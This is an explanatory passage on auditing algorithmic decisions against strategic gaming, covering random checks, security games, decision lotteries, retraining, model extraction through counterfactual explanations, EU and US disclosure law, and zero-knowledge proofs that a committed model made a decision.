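*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calculates how often an agency should check each kind of claim when claimants know the rates and respond in the way that is worst for the agency. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency generally has to check a claim more often when the payment is larger relative to the penalty. The paper cites Chinese export fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover. In the paper's model, a fine of five times the payment would deter false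 claims if the agency checked more than 20 percent of claims, and a fine of ten times the payment would deter them if it checked more than 10 percent. Under certain assumptions, an agency that adjusts its rates after seeing the claims does no better than one that announces fixed rates in advance.

Random checks also give an auditor a fair sample of all claims, and they can protect informants. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proves that if an agency picks every target at random with equal chances, an inspection reveals nothing about whether anyone reported the target. But with 500 possible targets, the agency would need an average of 500 inspections to reach a known offender. An agency that also acts on reports has to give up some of this protection.

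### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Targets often differ in value, so checking them equally often can be a mistake. Suppose the police have one checkpoint for two roads. An attack would do damage of 3 on the first road and 1 on the second. The checkpoint would stop any attack on the road where it stands. If the police always put it on the first road, the attacker takes the second and does damage of 1. If they toss a coin each day, he takes the first and does 1.5 on average. If they pick at random but give the first road a 75 percent chance, the expected damage is only 0.75 on either road, even if he knows the odds.

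Researchers call this a security game. The police commit to a set of probabilities, and the attacker studies them before choosing a target. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that solves such games for the airport's police. The program allows for several types of attacker, from terrorists to petty criminals, because the police don't know which they will face.

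Before ARMOR, the police often moved checkpoints predictably from week to week, according to Security Management's *software randomizes airport patrols* (2008). The program began scheduling checkpoints on the roads into the airport in August 2007 and dog patrols in the terminals that November. Officers could override a schedule, and ARMOR warned them if the change might make it worse.

Pita and colleagues report that the police were very positive after a six-month trial. This is evidence that a police force could use the method, but it doesn't show that the method prevented attacks, which are too rare for a six-month trial to measure a change. The fish inspections in Chile are better evidence that unpredictability changes behaviour. ARMOR's schedules are only as good as the values people assign to each target, so an auditor would need to examine those values as well as the random draws.

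### Drawing lots near the cutoff

A lender can also randomise the decision itself. In the earlier example, the lender has ten applicants at each score, and applicants will repay if their true score is at least 600. Faking each point costs an applicant slightly less than 1/50 of what the loan is worth to them. The lender could raise the chance of a loan by 1/51 with each point, from zero at 574 to certainty at 625. Faking a point would then cost at least as much as the added chance of a loan is worth, so nobody would fake. The lender would make about 64 bad loans and refuse about 64 good applicants.

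A published cutoff of 650 avoids these mistakes, but only by making good applicants waste effort on faking. If half of the applicants can't fake at all, the lottery still leads to about 127 mistakes, while the best published cutoff leads to 250.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. For a single score and a broad class of assumptions about how much effort it takes to change it, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change their score, and such a rule generally has to use randomness.

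The lender has to keep its promise once the scores are honest, as in Frankel and Kartik's proposal to underuse the score. Braverman and Garg prove that the decider has an incentive to abandon any lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. An auditor who confirms that the lender uses the published odds therefore also helps prevent gaming.

They suggest noisier data as an alternative, since a regulator can more easily limit what a lender sees than make the lender ignore what it knows. In some of their examples, noise that applicants can't control makes decisions more accurate and also fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can game the system.

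A lottery can also be less accurate than checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider a feature that unqualified people can fake well enough to match the best applicants exactly. If faking costs a quarter of what approval is worth, a lottery that deters faking loses at least three quarters of the benefit of perfect checks.

### Is it fair to treat like cases differently?

People may object that two identical applicants deserve the same answer, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may require it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, reply that this is impossible when there aren't enough places for everyone who deserves one. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only one can have it, but both can have the same chance. Following the philosopher John Broome, Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that a patient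 with a slightly weaker claim should still get a smaller chance.

Taken literally, this would sometimes give the kidney to a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival instead of one with a 99 percent chance. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose partial lotteries, in which the strongest candidates get places outright and those near the cutoff enter a lottery for the remaining places.

They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people. The aim was to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, and there were places for a quarter of the people. Choosing those with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3 percent of the time. When the top eighth got places outright and the next quarter drew lots for the remaining half of the places, the figure fell by 0.8 percentage points. In simulations with several deciders, small losses like this came with much larger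 falls in the share of people whom every decider rejected.

The loss was small partly because the predictions were weak, so people just above and below the cutoff hardly differed in risk. Jain and colleagues also tried a lottery based on disagreement between models. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 ranked high enough, and held a lottery for the remaining places, with each person's chances based on how many models had chosen them. With one type of model, the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for drawing lots near the cutoff at the same rate.

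Their argument is stronger for jobs and training places than for loans, because a lender can often approve everyone it expects to repay. They reject lotteries in criminal trials, where the court has to decide whether each accusation is true rather than compare defendants' claims.

### How an auditor can check a lottery

With a lottery, one pair of applications no longer proves anything, but an auditor can compare the results of many draws with the published odds. If the lender promises a 50 percent chance but gives women a 45 percent chance, the auditor needs about 780 applications from women to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Comparing men and women without published odds took about 1,560 applications from each group.

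She can check individual draws too if the decider commits to a seed, the number that determines them all. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes how airport security could do this. In the morning, officials choose a secret number and publish a commitment, a code that fixes the number without revealing it. They then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number. They apply a published formula to this sum and each traveller's name to decide whom to search. In the evening, officials reveal the secret number, so anyone can recalculate the day's decisions.

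The secret number stops travellers from predicting the draw, and the dice stop officials from choosing a convenient one. A lottery for a fixed list of people can be simpler. The blog Educated Guesswork recommends publishing the ordered list and the method first, then taking the seed from something nobody involved controls. Publishing the list first matters because organisers who could edit it after seeing the seed could choose the winners. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, picks members of a committee this way, using sources such as lottery results or the last digits of share prices.

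Public randomness beacons, which publish new random numbers at regular intervals, could also supply the seed. Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* describes one that spreads the work across several institutions, so users don't have to trust any single one.

### Retraining when people adapt

Many deciders respond to gaming by retraining their models on new data. People then adapt to the new model, which changes the data again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies where this cycle leads when the decider always picks the model with the lowest average error on the data people produced under the previous model. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on the data people produce in response to it, so retraining no longer changes it.

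A stable model can still be a poor one. Suppose the lender in the example starts with a published cutoff of 600 and everyone can fake 50 points. The 500 applicants with true scores from 550 to 599 all show a score of 600, as do the ten whose true score is 600. The lender sees that almost everyone at 600 defaults and raises the cutoff to 601. Applicants adapt, and the lender raises it again. At 625, slightly more than half of the applicants who show exactly that score repay, so the lender has no reason to refuse them and the cycle stops. The lender still makes 250 bad loans, all of which it could have avoided by moving straight to 650.

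Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining quickly reaches a stable model that is close to the best one if two conditions hold. Small changes to the model must have small enough effects on the data, and the measure of error must be suitably smooth and curved. A count of right and wrong decisions around a cutoff doesn't meet the second condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability guarantee to many more situations.

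*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers models that strongly influence their own data. For example, a video site shows people more of the videos it expects them to watch, so they watch those videos for longer. Suppose the true viewing time is the video's quality plus twice the prediction. A video of quality 1 with a prediction of 1 then gets new predictions of 3, 7, 15 and so on. With a large enough penalty for high predictions, the site can instead divide each new prediction by 4. The predictions then settle at half of each video's quality, which ranks the videos correctly.

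This is less reassuring about gaming, because Hardt's result depends on a stable link between a video's features and its quality, and people who fake features weaken that link. Retraining also requires confirmed outcomes, which is why the retrained fraud model at Coinbase still missed much of a sudden attack.

### Each update dates the last audit

Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a full audit can take several months. If a lender retrains its model monthly and the audit takes three months, the auditor's report describes a model that the lender has already replaced. The new model may treat groups less equally than the audited one did, or more equally.

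Forbidding any change to the audited answers would keep the audit result valid for longer, but it could prevent useful updates. Ajarra and Basu propose that the company tell the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then looks for models of these kinds that would keep the same gap in approval rates. This lets the company update its model within limits, but only if it can say in advance what kinds of model it might need.

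Auditors can also compare each new model with the original on the same cases, but Ceross and Zhu (2026) found in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period, a standard method was right about whether the gap between groups had changed in 78 audits, wrong in 3 and inconclusive in the rest. On the same data, another method was right in 376 audits and wrong in 43, including 13 in which it found that updating had reduced the gap.

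Part of the problem is that chance makes equal groups look unequal. In one of their examples, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the audit would measure an average increase of only 3 points, because sampling would usually produce a small gap for the original model too. Averaging over more periods of the same size doesn't remove this error.

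A lender could rerun an automated test after every update and do the full audit only after larger changes. It should also keep each old model so that an auditor can still examine the decisions that model made.

### Logging and limiting repeated attempts

Retraining removes some gaps, but a person with unlimited attempts can start looking for new ones straight away. Repeated attempts can help even someone who learns nothing from them. Braverman and Garg mention students who take the SAT, an American university admissions test, several times. If luck typically moves a score by 30 points (one standard deviation), the best of five attempts will average about 35 points higher than a single attempt. A university that uses the average of all attempts removes this advantage and gets a more accurate measure, but gives less credit to students who have improved.

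Limiting how often people can apply also slows learning. If finding a secret cutoff takes ten queries, a person who can apply once every three months needs more than two years to find it. But a broker who can choose what ten clients' applications show may find it in a day if the lender answers immediately. To prevent this, the lender would have to link applications that share an address, phone or adviser, which requires more personal data and may flag honest people who happen to use the same broker.

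A daily query limit protects better against copying a complex model than against finding a single gap. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* estimated that one such copying attack would need five million queries, which would take more than 13 years at 1,000 a day.

Limits matter even more for lotteries, because each new application is another draw. Even if one lender reuses an applicant's first result until her confirmed facts change, other lenders would give her new draws. Braverman and Garg point out that her overall chance of approval depends on how many deciders there are, so deciders might have to coordinate their lotteries.

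A log of every attempt is useful even without a limit, as it was at the European bank. Such a bank could require loan officers to justify each change to a customer's debts, and show auditors the first and last versions.

| Remedy | Effect on gaming | Effect on auditing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that are hard to fake | Makes gaming more expensive, or turns it into improvement | Easier, because the auditor can confirm the facts | Lost accuracy, and refusals of people without documents |
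| Random checks with published odds | Makes false claims unprofitable if checks and penalties are sufficient | Easier, because checks provide a fair sample | Inspections, and harm to people wrongly accused |
| Lotteries near the cutoff | Reduces the gain from each faked point | Needs many cases or a committed seed | Some worse decisions, and different results for identical people |
| Frequent retraining | Closes known gaps, but people adapt again | Harder, because each update dates the last audit | Repeated testing, and possibly a stable but poor model |
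| Logging and limiting attempts | Slows learning, though groups can share attempts | Logs help, but limits obstruct auditors without an exemption | Less privacy, and fewer chances for honest people to correct mistakes |

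## Changing who sees what: controlled access, court review and cryptographic proof

A decider can also keep its policy unchanged and control who knows what about it. A lender could give its regulator the whole model with its weights, tell refused applicants the reasons for their own refusals, and publish only a list of features. A broker would still have to learn the weights by submitting applications. This works only if the regulator keeps them secret and everyone else has some reason to trust the regulator's findings.

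### From the model's existence to its code

The table lists what a decider might disclose, roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the decider discloses | What an auditor gains | What someone gaming the policy gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | She knows there is something to test | Almost nothing |
| What the model predicts | She can ask whether that is the right outcome | Little |
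| Features | She can look for unlawful features and stand-ins for race or sex | He learns which facts to change, but not by how much |
| Reasons for one decision | She can check the decision against the file | He learns what to change first |
| Weights and cutoff | She can calculate any decision without a query | He can find the easiest change that gets a yes |
| Code | She can find exemptions and rules outside the model | He can find them too |

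Knowing what a model predicts can help an auditor a great deal without giving much help to anyone gaming the policy, as with the American hospital software that predicted costs instead of need. But the weights help the auditor and the broker in the same way, so the lender has good reason to show them only to the auditor.

Companies sometimes withhold only the part of the code that people would exploit. Cofone and Strandburg quote a 2014 paper saying that Reddit published its code except for "vote fuzzing", a part that spam programs could have used to attack the site. An auditor would still want to read the missing part, since a company could just as easily hide an unfair rule there.

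### How explanations reveal a model

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for each $1,000 of income, deducts 5 for each $1,000 of debt, and requires 60 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $8,000 gets 40 points, so the lender refuses her. It tells her she would have got the loan with $10,000 more income or $4,000 less debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision.

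If she knows that the model simply adds up weighted features, she can work out from these two figures that a dollar of debt counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar of income. That one letter is then enough for her to work out the lender's whole rule, which is to approve anyone whose income minus 2.5 times their debts is at least $30,000.

For a model of this type with 30 features, 30 such figures for one applicant would be enough. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* proves that a single explanation is enough if the lender reports the smallest overall change and measures its size in a suitable way, such as straight-line distance. The shortest path from an applicant to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change reveals the relative weights, and the end point shows where the boundary is. With a more complicated model, each explanation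 describes the boundary only near one applicant, so a broker would need many of them.

The lender could give figures only for facts it confirms. It could tell the applicant how much income she needs but say only that her debts were also too high. She couldn't work out from that letter how much debt to hide, but a broker with a second client whose debts were different could. If the second client has debts of $16,000 and learns that he needs an income of $70,000, the broker can see that $8,000 more debt requires $20,000 more income. Rounding the figures would make the broker's estimate less precise, but would also make the advice less useful to honest applicants.

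### What lenders must tell the people they refuse

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant its specific main reasons, or tell her she can ask for them. The lender can't just say her score was too low. The official commentary on the act's regulations says more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

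One method in the commentary compares a rejected applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If they averaged 40 points for payment history and 30 for debts, and she got 38 and 12, debt is the first reason the lender gives her. She learns much less about the model from this than she would from a counterfactual explanation, because the lender doesn't tell her how much debt would have been acceptable.

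The lender must disclose a main reason even if people might game it or its connection with repayment is obscure. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. A lender that refused people because of their phone location would have to say so, and applicants could start leaving their phones at home. The rule therefore gives lenders a reason to choose features that are hard to fake.

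The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court considered what this means after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that made the assessment, had failed to explain it adequately. In February 2025, the court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

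Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because she may not understand it. A detailed description of every step isn't enough either, as datenrecht.ch notes. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so European scoring companies may have to reveal more about their models to the people they score than American lenders do.

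If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (private) procedure. The CJEU also ruled that a country can't have a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

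This procedure suits claims about gaming. A judge who sees the model can ask whether the feature is easy to fake and whether the customer would learn anything that people can't already guess. It works less well against a broker who collects explanations from many clients, because each explanation may look harmless alone. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports that in March 2026 the Court allowed companies to refuse people who request personal data solely to seek compensation. The case didn't concern people who ask for explanations to copy a model, so it's unclear whether a company could refuse them too.

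### What regulators and researchers can see

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance and human oversight. A new regulation has delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for credit scoring and other uses listed with it, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026. The act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

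*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes the banks' relief at the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Meanwhile, lenders still have to explain automated decisions under the data protection rules.

Under the AI Act, the supervising authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. It can also demand the source code if it needs it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Because the authority must keep what it receives confidential, fraudsters would learn nothing from the disclosure, so fear of gaming would be a weak argument for the Act's exception for fraud detection. A fraud detector may also refuse an honest applicant just as firmly as a credit model does.

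The Digital Services Act gives several groups different kinds of access to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators get the full report, but the platform can publish a version without confidential information or details that would create serious security weaknesses.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers studying risks such as the spread of illegal content have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data that platforms don't publish. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If a platform thinks a request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security, it can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. As in the Austrian case, someone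 outside the company judges its claim that it needs secrecy.

### Proving a decision without showing the model

All these arrangements rely on someone who sees the secret. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues propose using cryptography to reduce that reliance. They accept that the process for choosing tax returns to audit may have to be partly secret to stop people from gaming it. But the tax agency could still prove that it chose its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

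*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work for an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. First, the insurer publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, as in the airport checkpoint scheme. It can make one by hashing the model's weights together with a long random number.

Next, an auditor supplies test cases, and the insurer proves that the committed model has some property, such as getting at least 95 percent of the cases right. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it shows that the statement is true without revealing anything else. Finally, whenever the insurer decides a claim, it gives the customer a proof that the decision came from the committed model. The customer can check this proof without seeing the model, and the insurer could not produce a valid one if it had switched models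 after the audit.

To make such a proof, the insurer has to express every step of the calculation as equations. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show how to do this for rounding. To prove that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover shows that

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*,

where *r* is at least 0 and less than 2*c*. If *a* is 17 and *c* is 5, the left side is 39. The correct answer, 3, leaves a remainder *r* of 9, which is allowed because it is less than 10. An answer of 4 would need a remainder of −1 and an answer of 2 would need 19, so neither passes.

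A large model involves billions of equations, too many for the customer to check one by one. Proof systems combine them into polynomials that match everywhere only if all the equations hold. If two polynomials of degree one million differ, they can match at no more than a million points. A customer who compares them at one point, chosen at random from 2<sup>124</sup>, would therefore miss a false proof less than once in 10<sup>25</sup> attempts. The insurer adds random values so that the comparison reveals nothing about the weights.

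### How much the proofs cost

ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can prove how a company trained a model as well as what the finished model does. The company commits to its training data and proves that it produced the weights from that data. Anyone can then propose a test of the data or weights, and the company publishes the result with a proof. Audits cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar system, Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a company trained a decision tree under fairness constraints.

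Language models are much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method lets a client check a proof in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights. Two newer systems are Solberg's *Sable* (2026) and FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November. For credit decisions, *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes how to prove the gap in approval rates between groups, using real mortgage applications from 2022.

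| System | Model or data | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | One training step on one image | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on precision |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One complete run | 388.3 seconds |
| ZK-SR117 | 32,768 mortgage applications | The approval gap, in 32 separate proofs | Under 4 seconds per proof |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A run of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
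| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | A run of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only the token (a word or part of a word) that follows the text. That could be enough for a yes or no on a loan, but not for a written explanation.

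Proving a decision still takes much more computation than making it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg calculates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so a lender that gets 100,000 applications of that length a year would pay $6,400 a year. A platform with a billion posts a day would pay $640,000 a day even if each proof cost a hundredth as much.

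The platform could instead commit to every decision and prove only those that an auditor then picks at random. If 1 percent of the decisions didn't come from the approved model, an auditor who picked 500 would have a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

A proof also requires a policy that gives exactly the same answer each time. Rounding differences can change a language model's answers, so Solberg replaces the model's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. If the model chooses words at random, the proof covers the random seed too. The whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3 percent of the time. A lender would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, and auditors would have to test that version.

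### What a proof leaves open

An insurer that knows the test cases before it commits to a model can prepare for them. Luck and colleagues built a model that was over 99 percent accurate in the audit but less than 30 percent accurate on new cases of the same kind. They found that six of nine published auditing schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating. The cryptography worked, but the schemes proved only how the models performed on the audit cases. To prevent this cheating, the auditor should choose fresh cases after the insurer has committed, and shouldn't reuse them once the insurer has seen them.

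Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. The makers of the hospital software could have proved that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. That proof would have been valid even though the software understated how sick the Black patients were.

A proof also doesn't show that the facts were true. If a loan officer understates a customer's debts, as happened at the European bank, the proof confirms only that the formula approves a customer with the debts the officer entered. The bank would also need a signed record of the debts from someone other than the officer.

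Proofs don't stop people from learning a policy by submitting cases, and they may slightly help a broker who does this. If the lender publishes a new commitment only when it changes its model, the broker can tell when his knowledge is out of date. The lender could avoid this by publishing a new commitment every week with a fresh random number, and proving only to the auditor whether the model behind it has changed.

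### Who checks the auditor

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that trusted outside auditors are rarely practical. An auditor needs access to trade secrets, rare expertise and strong security, and the company and its users may not agree on anyone they both trust. An alternative is multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. But the researchers estimate that training even a small image model this way, with protection against cheating, could require up to 5 petabytes of communication, at a cost of $450,000.

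In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue nearly the opposite, that auditors should see more. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a case would most affect the answer, and so find failures faster than by guessing. She can study parts of the model separately, and retrain it slightly to look for behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, documentation and internal test results.

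Deeper access is easier to justify for a large language model than for a 30-feature scorecard, which an auditor can largely reconstruct from a few hundred answers. Deeper access also handles unforeseen problems better than cryptography does, because a company can prove only that its model passes a test someone has already specified precisely, while an auditor who explores the model can discover what to test for. She could then turn her finding into a precise test, and the company would have to prove after each update that the model still passes, without another full audit.

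Giving more people access to the policy means more people could leak it. If 20 people at an auditing firm can see the weights and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises, where they could run tests on the company's computers and leave with the results but not the weights. The company's own employees could also leak the weights, so auditors add to an existing risk.

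An auditor may also be too lenient, particularly if the company pays her. The Digital Services Act bars audit fees that depend on the result. It also bars the auditing firm from providing other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules reduce obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the platform.

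A regulator could check the firm's work by having another firm submit the same cases to the same committed model. If the policy is consistent, the decisions should match, so a difference means someone made a mistake or gave false answers. The regulator could also test how thorough a firm is by giving it a copy of the model secretly altered to refuse more women and seeing whether the firm reports the problem.
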